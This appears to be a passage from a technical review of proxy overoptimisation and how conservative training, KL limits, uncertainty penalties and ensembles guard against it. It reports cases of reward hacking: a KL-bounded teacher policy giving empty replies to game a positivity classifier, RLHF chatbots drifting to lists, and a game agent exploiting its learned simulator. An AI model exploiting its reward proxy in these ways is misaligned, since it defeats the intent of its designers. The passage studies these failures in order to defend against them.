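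The problem is worst in new situations. Cohen and colleagues analyse an ideal imitator that gives weight to every hypothesis a computer program can express, with more weight for shorter programs. For each hypothesis about how people behave, there is another in which they behave that way until some event E first happens, and then maximise the proxy reward. The two make identical predictions before E, so earlier data cannot distinguish them. If describing the switch takes 20 extra bits, the second hypothesis has about a millionth of the weight of the first. A policy that maximises the proxy reward after E then has a KL divergence from the imitator of at most about 20 bits, or 14 nats, over its whole lifetime.

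More data doesn't help much, because the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened increases more slowly with the amount of data than any computable function that grows without limit.

To see whether real models behave this way, Cohen and colleagues trained a policy to play a teacher in a written conversation. The language model Mixtral played the student and also served as the reference. The reward was a separate classifier's score for how positive the student's replies were. The researchers built the policy so that it could not exceed a total KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for each 256-token conversation.

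The trained teachers often gave empty replies. The student then tended to give empty replies too, which the classifier scored as neutral (0.5). Most of the KL divergence came from the first few replies, because Mixtral predicts more empty replies once a conversation has become empty. With the same total KL budget, longer conversations had at least as large a share of empty replies, although their KL divergence per token was lower. A limit on KL divergence per token can therefore be misleading. GPT-3.5 preferred the untrained teacher's conversations to the 10-nat policy's 85% of the time and to the 20-nat policy's 89% of the time.

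A budget of 10 nats roughly corresponds to behaviour that the reference shows once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher repeatedly answers with silence in even one in 22,000 real conversations. If they are right, the policy stayed within 10 nats of the imitator but was more than 10 nats from real people. Their doubt rests on a guess about Mixtral's training data, not a measurement. How much the theorem matters in practice also depends on whether reward-maximising behaviour is usually simple to describe, which the experiment does not test.

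The objection matters most when the reference is supposed to guarantee acceptable behaviour. If the reference is only meant to keep the search where the reward model is accurate, it has to resemble the distribution that produced the judged answers. The two are identical when the reference model itself produced those answers. But people will have judged few, if any, answers of a kind that the model gives once in 22,000 attempts, so a budget of 10 nats is generous for this purpose too.

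Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible hypothesis assigns to it. These probabilities add up to less than 1, and the system uses the remainder as the probability of asking a person for help. Under the theory's assumptions, requests for help become rare over time. If the truth is among the plausible hypotheses, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the trusted people would, so a KL limit relative to the imitator is at least as strict as one relative to those people. Nobody knows how to compute such an imitator for a realistic problem, and Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend a group of ordinary models as a substitute when the outcome could be catastrophic.

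### What the limit costs

A limit on how much more probable an output can become applies to good outputs as well as bad ones. The table gives the largest increase each method allows. Where this depends on the range of scores, we assume scores between 0 and R.

| Method | Largest factor | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | N | 100 for N = 100 |
| Quantiliser | 1/q | 100 for q = 0.01 |
| Conditioning on a target | 1/P(S) | 1,000 if one reference design in 1,000 is predicted to meet the target |
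| χ² penalty | 1 + R/β | 21 for R = 1 and β = 0.05 |
| KL penalty | e^(R/β) | 485 million for R = 1 and β = 0.05 |

If the reference distribution produces an excellent design once in a million draws, a method with a factor of 100 finds it at most once in 10,000 attempts. The regret guarantees omit this loss because they compare the search only with policies that the reference distribution covers well. Wang and colleagues, who trained language models to minimise worst-case regret, object to KL penalties for this reason and don't use one in their objective. Caution about the reward can also be excessive. In their experiments, a standard method that maximises the worst plausible reward reached a peak gold score of 0.79, compared with 1.20 for an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm.

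Holly, Silber and colleagues (2026), in *The Offline-Frontier Shift*, measured what is lost by staying near the data in design problems with several competing goals, where the aim is to find the best achievable trade-offs. They compared generative models, which tend to stay near the data, with evolutionary searches that optimise a learned proxy. They removed the best designs from the data in stages, so that the remaining designs lay further from the best trade-offs each time. The generative models' average error, measured as distance from those trade-offs, rose from 0.33 to 0.46. The evolutionary searches' error was lower throughout and rose less, from 0.11 to 0.17. The problems were standard mathematical test functions, which may be easier to extrapolate than a protein's fluorescence or a person's opinion of an essay.

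Holly and colleagues also prove that a method can improve on the data only as far as the distribution of its results moves away from the results in the data. The designs themselves can still be familiar. If a small change to a known design greatly improves it, a search can find the improvement without going far. But when the best designs differ from the known ones in many ways at once, a search that stays close will miss them, and the designer needs a proxy that remains useful further from the known designs.

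## Training the model to score unfamiliar inputs low

A designer can lower the proxy's scores for unfamiliar inputs instead of restricting the search. In the straight-line example, the designer could keep the line 3x + 1/6 up to x = 1, where the measurements end, and subtract k(x − 1)² beyond that point. The penalised score peaks at x = 1 + 3/(2k), so k determines which design the search returns. The table shows the results of a search from 0 to 10.

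| k | Design chosen | Its score | True value | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 30.2 | −60 | 64 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 7.7 | 0 | 4 |
| 1.5 | 2 | 4.7 | 4 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.3 | 3.6 | 3.5 | 0.5 |

With k = 1.5, the search finds the best design even though the penalised score is still too high everywhere between x = 1 and about x = 3.15, because the search depends only on where that score peaks.

Setting k too large does little harm, because the chosen design then moves back towards x = 1, which is worth 3. The regret stays below 1 however large k becomes. If k is below 0.75, the search returns a design worse than the best measured one, and the loss grows quickly as k shrinks. A designer who is unsure should therefore prefer a large k.

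The best k depends on how sharply the true curve bends beyond x = 1. If it bent three times as sharply there, the best k would be 4.5, and k = 1.5 would return a design worth only 2. The measurements between 0 and 1 would be the same in both cases.

Holding back some of the data does not solve this problem. Suppose the designer fits a line to the measurements below x = 0.5, penalises its predictions beyond that point, and checks which values of k identify the best held-back design. The fitted slope is 3.5, and every k from 0 to 3.5 gives the correct answer, x = 1. The check rules out k = 5 as too cautious but cannot rule out k = 0.5, because the true value never decreases over the measured range.

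### Conservative objective models

Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*, apply the penalty during training, at the inputs that a search actually finds. Their method, COMs for short, repeats these steps:

1. Take designs from the dataset.
2. From each one, follow the current model's gradient uphill for 50 steps.
3. Adjust the model to lower its scores on the designs found, raise its scores on the designs in the data, and fit the measured values.

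Training minimises the loss

α · (average score of designs found − average score of designs in the data) + ½ · (average squared error on the data)

The constant α serves the same purpose as k. Without the term that raises scores on the training data, the model would also score familiar designs too low.

A simplified case shows what this loss does. Suppose the model is a table with a separate score for each design, and the set of designs found stays fixed. Let d be a design's share of the data, μ its share of the designs found, and y its measured value. The loss is then lowest when the design's score is

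y − α(μ/d − 1)

If α is 0.1 and a design makes up 1% of the data but 5% of the search's results, the model scores it 0.4 below its measured value. A design in the data that the search never finds gets a score 0.1 above its measured value. The underestimate is therefore largest for designs whose share of the search's results most exceeds their share of the data, as a ratio. Averaged over the search's results, the score is too low by α(C − 1), where C is the coverage coefficient from earlier, the average of μ/d over those results.

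Nothing in this table would stop the score of a design outside the data from falling forever. A neural network limits the fall because its scores for similar designs are linked. Trabucco and colleagues also adjust α automatically during training, so that the average score of the designs found exceeds that of the data by at most a constant τ. They rescale the measured values to a standard deviation of 1 and set τ to 0.5 for designs made of continuous numbers and 2 for sequences. These settings worked across their tasks, but a fixed τ is a guess about how much improvement is plausible.

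Their theorem states that if α is large enough, the model's average score on the designs found is at most their average true value. It makes several assumptions:

- The true value changes at a limited rate as the design changes, and the model is able to change considerably faster.
- The search includes some random noise, so it has a chance of reaching any design.
- The network behaves like an extremely wide one, whose output changes almost linearly with its weights during training.

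The theorem does not give a value for α that a designer could calculate from the data. It also covers only the average, so a model that scored nine designs 1 point too low and one design 8 points too high would satisfy it. The paper's introduction makes the stronger claim that COMs never overestimate unfamiliar designs close to the data. The final search starts from the best design in the data, where the error may differ from the average over all starting points. The researchers acknowledge that the bound needs an extra allowance for this, which grows with the distance between the final design and those found from other starting points.

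The method adapts conservative Q-learning, which Kumar and colleagues published in 2020 for learning policies from fixed records. Conservative Q-learning trains a value function to predict future reward, lowering its predictions for actions it currently rates highly and raising them for the recorded actions. Overestimates are especially harmful here because Q-learning uses its own predictions for the next step as training targets, so overrating one action tends to make it overrate the earlier actions that lead to it. As with COMs, the guarantee applies to an average, here the policy's expected value in each situation, so the model may still overrate individual actions.

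### Results on Design-Bench

Trabucco and colleagues tested COMs on seven tasks from *Design-Bench*. For most tasks, the benchmark hides the best known designs, for example the top half of the eight-letter DNA sequences and the top 60% of the robot bodies. It rescales true values so that the worst of all known designs, including the hidden ones, scores 0 and the best scores 1. A method's main result is the score of its best proposal out of 128, averaged over several runs.

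By this measure, COMs were within one standard deviation of the best method on four of the seven tasks, compared with three for plain gradient ascent on an ordinary model. On a normalised average over all the tasks, COMs scored 0.985. The next best, at 0.852, was also a simple method, gradient ascent on the average prediction of several models.

The median of the 128 proposals is more relevant to someone who cannot test them all. The table shows it for six tasks.

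| Task | Source of true values | Best design shown to the methods | Plain gradient ascent | COMs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNA, 8 letters | Measurements of every sequence | 0.439 | 0.609 | 0.497 |
| DNA, 50 letters | Neural network | 0.593 | 0.593 | 0.608 |
| Superconductors | Random forest | 0.399 | 0.476 | 0.386 |
| Robot body (Ant) | Simulation | 0.565 | 0.134 | 0.519 |
| Robot body (D'Kitty) | Simulation | 0.884 | 0.509 | 0.885 |
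| Hopping robot's controller | Simulation | 1.000 | 0.092 | 0.375 |

Conservative training helped most on the three robot tasks, where plain gradient ascent usually produced poor designs. On superconductors and short DNA sequences, it led to worse designs than ordinary training did. For the hopping robot, the best of the 128 COMs proposals beat every other method's best by a factor of about 1.3, but the typical proposal was still much worse than a controller already in the data. A designer who used one of these proposals without testing it would probably have done better to keep the known controller.

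COMs also made it less important to stop at the right moment. With an ordinary model, the true value of the designs rose for some number of gradient steps and then soon fell, whereas with COMs it stayed high over a wider range of steps. This helps when the designer cannot measure where the peak is.

### When the truth is another learned model

Some of the benchmark's "true" values come from learned models, which a search could also exploit. For the superconductors, the evaluator is a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Its output is always an average of values from its training data, so even an implausible chemical formula gets a value within the range of real superconductors. Plain gradient ascent may therefore look safer on this task than it would in a laboratory.

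Neural networks supply the values for the 50-letter DNA sequences and for a task on fluorescent proteins. On held-out real sequences, their predictions had rank correlations of 0.86 and 0.85 with the measurements, but they may be less accurate on sequences that a search has produced. For the DNA task, the predictions differed enough from the measurements that Trabucco and colleagues replaced the measured values in the dataset with predictions. On the protein task, eight of the ten methods got a best score of 0.864 or 0.865, so the task hardly distinguishes between them.

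The problem affects comparisons between methods. In their review, Kim and colleagues warn that learned evaluators can be manipulated. They also consider the short DNA tasks too constrained, because simple gradient ascent already does very well on them. That leaves few tasks that are both difficult and reliably scored. The controller task uses a simulator but scores each controller on a single run, and later researchers have dropped it as too noisy.

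Newer benchmarks address parts of this. Kim and colleagues describe Ehrlich functions, which are exact formulas that imitate some difficulties of real biological sequences, such as nonviable sequences and mutations whose effects depend on each other. A formula has no learned errors to exploit, though it may miss patterns found in real molecules. They also describe a 2025 benchmark with a stability score, which checks whether the designs throughout a search beat the best one in the data. This is useful because a method that is good only at one chosen step is of little help to a designer who doesn't know which step to choose.

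### Smoothing the model

Other methods are designed to make the model less erratic rather than to lower its scores. *RoMA* (Yu, Ahn and colleagues, 2021) does this in two stages. The first stage trains the model on designs with added random noise. Each training step finds the small change to the model's weights that most increases the error, then trains the model to do well despite that change. The second stage, during the search, adjusts the weights slightly before each move to make the score flatter around the current design, while penalising large changes in the score itself. The search then moves along the adjusted model's gradient.

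Smoothing the model works against narrow peaks of false value, like those behind adversarial examples. It doesn't protect against the straight line, which is already smooth. Making the line a little flatter would slow the search, but the search would still go past x = 2. Smoothing can also remove real features. Trabucco and colleagues point out that it may fail when the true value changes abruptly, as it can when one letter of a protein sequence changes.

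Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Incorporating Surrogate Gradient Norm to Improve Offline Optimization Techniques*, penalise a different kind of sensitivity. They suppose that some small change to the model's weights would turn it into the true function. If no change of that size moves the predictions much, the predictions must already be close to the truth. They measure how far the average prediction on the data could move when the weights change by at most ρ. This is approximately

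ρ · ‖gradient of the average prediction with respect to the weights‖

and training keeps it below a threshold. The gradient here describes how the prediction responds to the model's weights, whereas RoMA's second stage flattens its response to the design.

For a straight line wx + b fitted between 0 and 1, the average prediction is 0.5w + b. Its gradient with respect to w and b is (0.5, 1) for every line, so the penalty cannot change the fit. The supporting assumption also fails here, because changing w and b cannot turn a line into a curve. Dao and colleagues prove that low sensitivity on the data implies a bound on sensitivity for new data, but their proof treats the data as a random sample from the distribution of interest, and a search produces designs from a different distribution. The team did find lower sensitivity on designs produced by searches, for example 0.63 instead of 1.07 for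 gradient ascent on ten-letter DNA sequences.

Adding the penalty to 11 existing methods on four tasks raised the best score in 35 of the 44 cases, lowered it in four and left it unchanged in five. On a scale where the best known design scores 100, the 35 improvements averaged 1.9 points, and many were smaller than the variation between runs. For COMs, the four changes were +0.4, +0.3, −0.3 and −0.7, so there is no sign that the penalty adds much to a model that is already conservative.

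### Comparisons with simple methods

The same experiments also compare the methods without the new penalty, and were run by researchers who had not invented those methods. The table shows the average score of each method's best design. CMA-ES is an older evolutionary search that repeatedly samples designs around the best-scoring ones. Here it uses an ordinary learned model, with no protection against the model's errors.

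| Method | Robot body (Ant) | DNA, 8 letters | DNA, 10 letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient ascent | 0.303 | 0.980 | 0.651 |
| Gradient ascent on the lowest of several predictions | 0.385 | 0.980 | 0.681 |
| CMA-ES | 1.955 | 0.928 | 0.668 |
| COMs | 0.897 | 0.955 | 0.645 |
| RoMA | 0.569 | 0.665 | 0.550 |

COMs far outperformed plain gradient ascent on the robot body task but not on either DNA task. RoMA did worse than plain gradient ascent on both DNA tasks. Yu and colleagues had reported much better results for RoMA, which ranked first on four of six tasks and second on the other two. Different settings or task versions may explain the gap, but it is a reason not to rely on a method's score in the paper that introduced it.

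CMA-ES had by far the highest score on the robot body, though its results varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 1.484. In the earlier experiments by Trabucco and colleagues, its best proposal on this task averaged 1.214, but its median proposal scored −0.045, below the worst known design, compared with a median of 0.519 for COMs. A laboratory that could test all 128 proposals might therefore prefer CMA-ES, while a user who had to build one untested design should prefer COMs.

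More recent comparisons have not settled which approach is best. Qian and colleagues tested 25 methods on five tasks in 2026, and their own had the best average rank, 3.1, just as COMs and RoMA did best in their own developers' experiments. Their method assembles sequences of steadily improving designs from the data, then trains a generative model to produce more of them, so it does not depend on lowering the scores of unfamiliar designs. Kim and colleagues write that published comparisons often leave it unclear whether a gain comes from a better model, a better search or chance.

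The choice of measure can also reverse a ranking. Before the study by Holly and colleagues, most comparisons on problems with several goals used hypervolume, the size of the region of outcomes that the proposed designs match or beat. On one standard problem, the best generative method had a higher hypervolume than the best evolutionary search (5.67 against 5.57), but the generative method's designs were on average more than three times as far from the best achievable trade-offs. A few excellent designs can produce a large hypervolume even when most of the others are poor.

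### Using a different search

COMs are trained against the same kind of search that is later run on them. The final search takes 50 gradient steps, as the training searches do, and starts from a design in the data. Trabucco and colleagues chose this setup to keep the search where training had made the model conservative. The method works because the searches match, but this also limits how the trained model can be used. A search that starts elsewhere, or changes many parts of a design at once, may reach designs whose scores were never lowered in training.

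Dao and colleagues criticise COMs because the method covers only part of the unfamiliar region. Their earlier paper, *Boosting Offline Optimizers with Surrogate Sensitivity* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024), argues that correcting a model in regions the search rarely visits achieves little. Both points are fair, but the second partly supports COMs, because the method corrects the model along the paths its own search takes. The team instead proposes making the whole model less sensitive, which does not guarantee accuracy along any particular path.

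Holly and colleagues come closer to testing what happens when the search method changes. They ran an evolutionary search on models trained with several methods, including COMs and RoMA. But their main comparisons give either the best result across the training methods or the average over all of them, which does not show whether the conservative models in particular still performed well.

At best, conservative training therefore produces a model whose scores are low enough, on average, along the paths of one search procedure. It does not make the model robust in general. This can be sufficient if the designer keeps to that procedure and the penalty is large enough, but only measurements beyond the original data can confirm that it is. Anyone who switches to a stronger search should retrain the model using that search.

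According to Kim and colleagues, Beckham and Pal showed that COMs train a single network both to predict a design's value and to judge how much it resembles the training data. A low score may therefore mean that a design is bad or only that it is unfamiliar. Beckham and Pal proposed using a separate network for each task so that a designer could tell the difference.

A designer can partly check whether the penalty works, without new measurements, by running several different searches on the trained model and comparing the highest scores they find. If an evolutionary search finds designs that score far above anything found by the search used in training, the penalty has missed a region. Some of those designs may be real improvements, but the model's conservative training is no reason to trust their scores.

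## Estimating what the model does not know

A conservative model gives low scores to both bad designs and unfamiliar ones. A separate estimate of uncertainty could distinguish the two, but it comes from the same limited data as the scores.

Uncertainty can come from noise or from ignorance. If a laboratory measures one protein ten times and gets ten different values, the spread is noise, and researchers call the resulting uncertainty aleatoric. If the laboratory has never measured any protein from a particular family, its uncertainty about that family comes from ignorance, and researchers call it epistemic. More data reduces ignorance but does not make the next measurement less noisy. A neural network can learn to predict noise from the scatter of the measurements around its predictions, but where there are no measurements, its noise estimate is an extrapolation. A search meant to avoid the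 model's errors should therefore penalise ignorance. Penalising noise would steer the search away from familiar designs that give variable results.

### Ensembles and Gaussian processes

An ensemble is a group of models trained on the same task from different random starting points or on different samples of the data. The models should agree where the data determine the answer and may disagree elsewhere.

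Suppose three models fit the earlier measurements of 4x − x² between x = 0 and x = 1. One is the straight line 3x + 1/6, another is the true curve, and the third lies halfway between them. None is wrong by more than 0.17 on the data.

| Design x | Line | Halfway | True curve | Average | Average minus one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2 | 3.1 | 3.0 | 3.1 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 6.2 | 5.1 | 4.0 | 5.1 | 4.2 |
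| 3.5 | 10.7 | 6.2 | 1.8 | 6.2 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 30.2 | −14.9 | −60 | −14.9 | −51.7 |

The average of the three models' predictions peaks at x = 3.5, where the true value is only 1.75. The models disagree so much there that subtracting one standard deviation cuts the score from 6.2 to 2.6. The penalised score peaks at x = 2.15, where the true value is 3.98. Taking the lowest of the three predictions at each x gives a score that peaks at the best design, x = 2.

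This works because the models bend differently beyond the data. Three straight lines fitted to the same measurements would be identical, so their predictions would never differ and the search would go to x = 10. Fitting the lines to different data, one to the lower half, one to the upper half and one to all of it, helps little. At x = 10 they predict 35, 26 and 30, with a standard deviation of about 4, but the true value is −60.

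A Gaussian process produces error bars that widen with distance from the data. The designer assumes that the true function typically varies by an amount s and that its values stay similar over a length ℓ. In the usual version, the function's values at two designs a distance d apart have correlation ρ = e^(−d²/2ℓ²). After one exact measurement, the standard deviation at distance d is s√(1 − ρ²), which is 0.47s at ℓ/2, 0.80s at ℓ and almost exactly s at 3ℓ.

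The value of s limits how wide the error bars can grow, so they can still be far too narrow. With s = 3, ℓ = 1 and a prior average of 0, the process would predict about 0 ± 3 at x = 10. But a pessimistic search would still avoid x = 10, because the low end of that range is well below the value of 3 measured at x = 1.

Kim and colleagues point out that the computation a Gaussian process needs grows with the cube of the number of data points, so doubling the data multiplies the computation by eight. Designers with large datasets often use ensembles instead, whose estimates can be less reliable. When new measurements are possible, methods such as Bayesian optimisation add the uncertainty to the score to find informative candidates. Jin and colleagues observe that pessimism subtracts the uncertainty instead.

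### An agent that exploited its simulator

When planning in a world model, errors can accumulate over many steps because each prediction starts from the previous one. Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, trained an agent entirely inside a learned simulator of a video game in which monsters shoot fireballs at the player. The score is the number of time steps survived, up to 2,100. They recorded 10,000 games played with random moves and trained the simulator to predict the next frame and whether the player dies. They then used an evolutionary algorithm to search for the controller that survived longest in the simulator.

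In early experiments, the controller found a way of moving that in some runs stopped the simulated monsters from shooting. When a fireball began to form, the controller could move in a way that made it vanish. These tricks don't work in the real game. The controller could also read the simulator's internal state, which made the simulator's errors easier to exploit.

Ha and Schmidhuber made exploitation harder by adding randomness. Their simulator draws each next frame from a predicted distribution, and a temperature setting controls how random the draw is.

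| Temperature | Average score in the simulator | Average score in the game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

At the lowest temperature, the simulated monsters never fired, and the controller trained against them scored slightly lower in the real game than random moves, which score 210. The controller trained at 1.15 scored higher in the game than in the simulator. Randomness probably helps because a precise sequence of moves no longer has a predictable effect in the simulator. But the temperature is the same in familiar and unfamiliar situations, so it does not measure the model's ignorance. Choosing the best temperature also required tests in the real game, which a designer with only recorded data cannot run.

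### Penalising or ending unfamiliar plans

Two methods from 2020 train a world model on a fixed dataset and then train a policy inside that model. Both treat familiar situations differently from unfamiliar ones.

Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, subtract a penalty from the reward for taking action a in situation s:

penalised reward = r(s, a) − λu(s, a)

Here u estimates the world model's error. The method comes with a proof that the total penalised reward is never above the policy's true total reward, as long as u is large enough:

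1. The gap between a policy's predicted and true total reward is a sum over the steps of the imagined run. Each step contributes the difference in future value between where the model predicts the action will lead and where it really leads.
2. That difference is at most c times the distance between the predicted and true distributions of the next situation, where c limits how large future value can be.
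3. If u is never smaller than that distance, a penalty with λ = γc is at least as large as each step's contribution. (The discount factor γ, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less.)

The value of the policy that maximises the penalised total is therefore at least the value of any other policy minus 2λ times the total of u along that other policy's imagined run. As with other forms of pessimism, u only has to be small along one good policy's imagined run for this bound to be useful.

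The theory requires a severe penalty. If γ = 0.99 and rewards are at most 1, then c = 100 and λ = 99, so an estimated error of 1% nearly cancels the largest reward a step can give. In practice, Yu and colleagues let the user choose λ.

They also admit that their practical version of u has no guarantee. They train several networks, each of which predicts an average outcome and a spread, and use the largest predicted spread as u. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says that the penalty in such methods typically measures ignorance by disagreement within an ensemble. But *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024) points out that the original experiments tried only this noise-based estimate, and that later researchers introduced estimates based on disagreement.

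MOPO still worked fairly well, scoring higher than the unpenalised method it builds on in 11 of 12 standard datasets of simulated robot movements. It also handled tasks that required behaviour outside the data. In one, the records came from a two-legged robot learning to run, and the new reward was for jumping while running. The best recorded run would have earned 1,809, and the best method that stayed close to recorded behaviour earned 1,070. MOPO earned 4,017. Without the penalty, the average was 2,971, and the results varied about nine times as much between runs. MOPO did poorly on some records with little variety. On one such dataset, it scored 18 on a scale where an expert scores 100, while a method that stayed near the recorded behaviour scored 81.

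*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) treats a pair of situation and action as "known" only if the model's prediction for it is guaranteed to be within a distance α of the truth. When the policy reaches an unknown pair in a simulated run, it moves to a halt state and receives a large negative reward at every later step. The model may be accurate on many unknown pairs, but the method does not rely on it without a guarantee.

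They prove two limits on the gap between a policy's value in this pessimistic model and its true value. If γ = 0.99 and rewards run from −1 to 1, a policy's total reward lies between −100 and 100. If the policy first enters the unknown region after T steps, the halt lowers its value by at most 200 × 0.99ᵀ, which is 73 for T = 100 but only 1.3 for T = 500. In the worst case, any method that uses only the records suffers a loss of roughly this kind. Errors in the known region can raise or lower the value by up to 19,800α. With α = 0.01 this is 198, almost the entire range, so the guarantee is useful only when the model is extremely accurate on the pairs classed as known.

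In practice, MOReL trains four models and treats a state-action pair as unknown if any two models' predictions for it differ by more than a chosen threshold. Planning without this safeguard worked well at first, but on three of the four simulated robots the policy could deteriorate quickly after a few hundred training steps. With the safeguard, the policy improved almost steadily, and its value in the pessimistic model never rose far above its true value.

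MOReL averaged 64 on the standard datasets, compared with 37 for MOPO and 55 for conservative Q-learning. MOPO scored higher than MOReL on all four datasets for one robot, but MOReL scored higher on all eight for the other two. The scores came from separate papers whose methods differed in other ways, so they do not show whether a halt is better than a penalty. Yu and colleagues argue that a penalty has the advantage of letting a policy take a few risky steps before returning to familiar states.

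### World-model agents since 2025

Recent agents still use both ideas. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) applies a MOPO-style uncertainty penalty when training policies for real robots. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ends imagined runs in unknown regions, as MOReL does, but gives stopping there a value of zero instead of a negative reward. This discourages a policy from entering those regions only if continuing would have had a value above zero. In a task where most rewards are negative, a policy could gain by entering unknown regions to end the run.

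Another response is to repair the model. Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026), in *RENEW*, propose showing people two imagined runs and asking which is more physically realistic. If people were asked which run is *better* instead, they might choose one that reaches the goal of a maze sooner by passing through a wall. The method trains the world model to give the more realistic run a higher probability, and uses disagreement within an ensemble to decide where to ask.

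With 1,600 comparisons in a 10-by-10 maze, targeting by disagreement between models raised the share of correct predictions from 88% to 97%, against 93% when the comparisons started from random places. On the puzzle game Sokoban, targeted comparisons improved the model, while random ones made it worse. A program that knew the true rules supplied the answers, so the experiments do not show how well people would do. Bhamidipaty and colleagues measured prediction errors and disagreement, but not whether policies stopped exploiting the model. Targeting by disagreement will tend to miss errors that all the models share.

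A designer can also limit how far ahead the agent plans. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* shows that exploitation can be unavoidable even when only a few policies are compared. It then relaxes the definition of exploitation and derives a planning horizon within which exploitation in this relaxed sense cannot occur. An agent that can act in the real environment can also check its predictions there, but *Quo Vadis, World Modeling?* (2026) observes that agents today rarely judge well when to do so.

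### Ensembles of reward models

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste and colleagues tested ensembles in the gold-model experiment. Each ensemble had five proxies that started from the same pretrained language model and were trained on the same comparisons. The proxies differed only in the order of their training data and the starting weights of their output layers. The researchers combined the five scores by taking the average, the lowest score, or the average minus a multiple of the variance. They also ran a version with a quarter of the labels reversed to imitate disagreement between human judges.

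For best-of-N, the two cautious rules showed no overoptimisation up to N = 12,500. The plain average did overoptimise when labels were noisy. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced overoptimisation but needed a small KL penalty to prevent it. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which reduced performance considerably.

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) got less encouraging results. They trained on real human preferences and varied the models more. They pretrained five language models with different random seeds, then trained five reward models from each. All 25 had similar accuracy on held-out data. But when two reward models from different pretrained models each picked the best of 16 answers, they disagreed more than half the time.

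Ensembles of reward models built from different pretrained models worked better than ensembles built from just one. With best-of-N on a summarisation task, a larger reward model scored the selected summaries above ordinary ones 90% of the time for the mixed ensemble, 87% for an ensemble with shared pretraining and 85% for a single reward model. The larger model had been trained on the same preference data as the smaller ones. Evaluation with a separate language model that had not seen those data showed more exploitation after reinforcement learning.

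Even the varied ensembles failed when every member made the same mistake. About 8% of the answers in a chatbot's preference data were lists, and people did not favour them. After training against the ensemble, about half of the chatbot's answers were lists. Summaries trained for quality doubled in length, and those trained for factual accuracy became short and left out numbers. Eisenstein and colleagues attribute this to a known weakness of ensembles, which can underestimate uncertainty far from the training data because all the members extrapolate the same way.

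Adding models to an ensemble does not reduce an error they all share. Suppose each model's error is the sum of a shared part and an individual part, both with a standard deviation of 1. The standard deviation of the error is then 1.41 for one model, 1.10 for the average of five, and still 1.00 for the average of a thousand. The spread between the models reflects only the individual part. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves a similar result for policies: training on a growing ensemble converges to the policy that suits the biased average reward.

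Other researchers train one reward model to output a distribution of possible rewards. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive a single cautious score from such a distribution. They imagine an adversary who can shift the distribution towards low rewards but pays β for each nat of KL divergence. The worst case is

cautious score = −β log(average of e^(−r/β))

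A very large β gives the average reward, and a β close to zero gives the lowest possible reward. If the distribution is normal, the formula equals the average minus variance/(2β). All three rules that Coste and colleagues tested are therefore versions of it. The table shows an answer that eight of ten reward models score as 1 and two score as −1.

| β | Cautious score | Average minus variance/2β |
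|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| 0.1 | −0.84 | −2.60 |

In the last row, the variance rule gives a score far below that of any of the ten models. Hahami and colleagues suggest using the coefficient of the KL penalty as β, which leaves nothing extra to tune. With the coefficient of 0.01 that Coste and colleagues used, this would multiply the variance by 50, but Coste and colleagues found a multiplier of 0.5 best for best-of-N. Hahami and colleagues stress that the formula is only as good as the distribution, and that with five models the estimated variance is typically off by about 71%.

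### Error bars for designs chosen by the model

Unlike ensembles and Gaussian processes, conformal prediction offers a practical guarantee about its error bars. In its simplest form, the designer holds back some measured examples and finds the distance from the true value within which 90% of the model's predictions fall. For a new input from the same source, an interval extending that distance either side of the prediction contains the true value about 90% of the time, however poor the model is.

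A search breaks this guarantee because its designs come from a different distribution, which itself depends on the training data. *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem* (Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues, 2022) restores the guarantee by weighting each held-back example in proportion to its probability under the design process divided by its probability under the process that generated the data. The new design is weighted in the same way, and its unknown error is treated as infinite. If the weights of the held-back examples add up to 999, a design with a weight above 111 carries more than a tenth of the total weight, so its 90% interval is infinitely wide.

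When there is too little data to set any aside, a version that needs more computation tries each possible value for the new design. For each value, it retrains the model with that value included, leaving out the other examples in turn, and keeps the value if the design's error is not unusually large compared with the errors on the other examples.

Fannjiang and colleagues tested this version on fluorescent proteins that varied at 13 positions, using measurements of all 8,192 variants. They trained models on up to 384 variants and sampled designs with a bias towards high predictions. For blue fluorescence, the 90% intervals contained the true value about 90% to 92% of the time. When the bias was strong and training data were scarce, many intervals covered the whole range of measured values and so did not narrow down the true value.

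For red fluorescence, the intervals gave a reason to stop strengthening the search. Predicted brightness kept rising as the search became stronger, but beyond a moderate strength, the lower end of the interval exceeded the brightness of a known parent protein less often. A laboratory could see this without measuring any new designs. In a second experiment, on the protein shell of a virus used in gene therapy, more than 17% of designs from the strongest search received infinite intervals.

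The guarantee requires that the design process never produce anything the original process could not have produced, and that the designer know or estimate each design's probability under both processes. This is often feasible for proteins, because laboratories choose how to mutate them. It is much less practical for a language model. A policy 10 nats from the reference distribution typically makes its answers about 22,000 times as probable as they were under the reference, so finite 90% intervals would take roughly 200,000 held-back answers with true values. The 90% is also an average over designs, so a laboratory that computes 1,000 intervals and builds the design with the highest lower end has again selected for errors in its favour.

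### Whether ignorance is easier to detect than error

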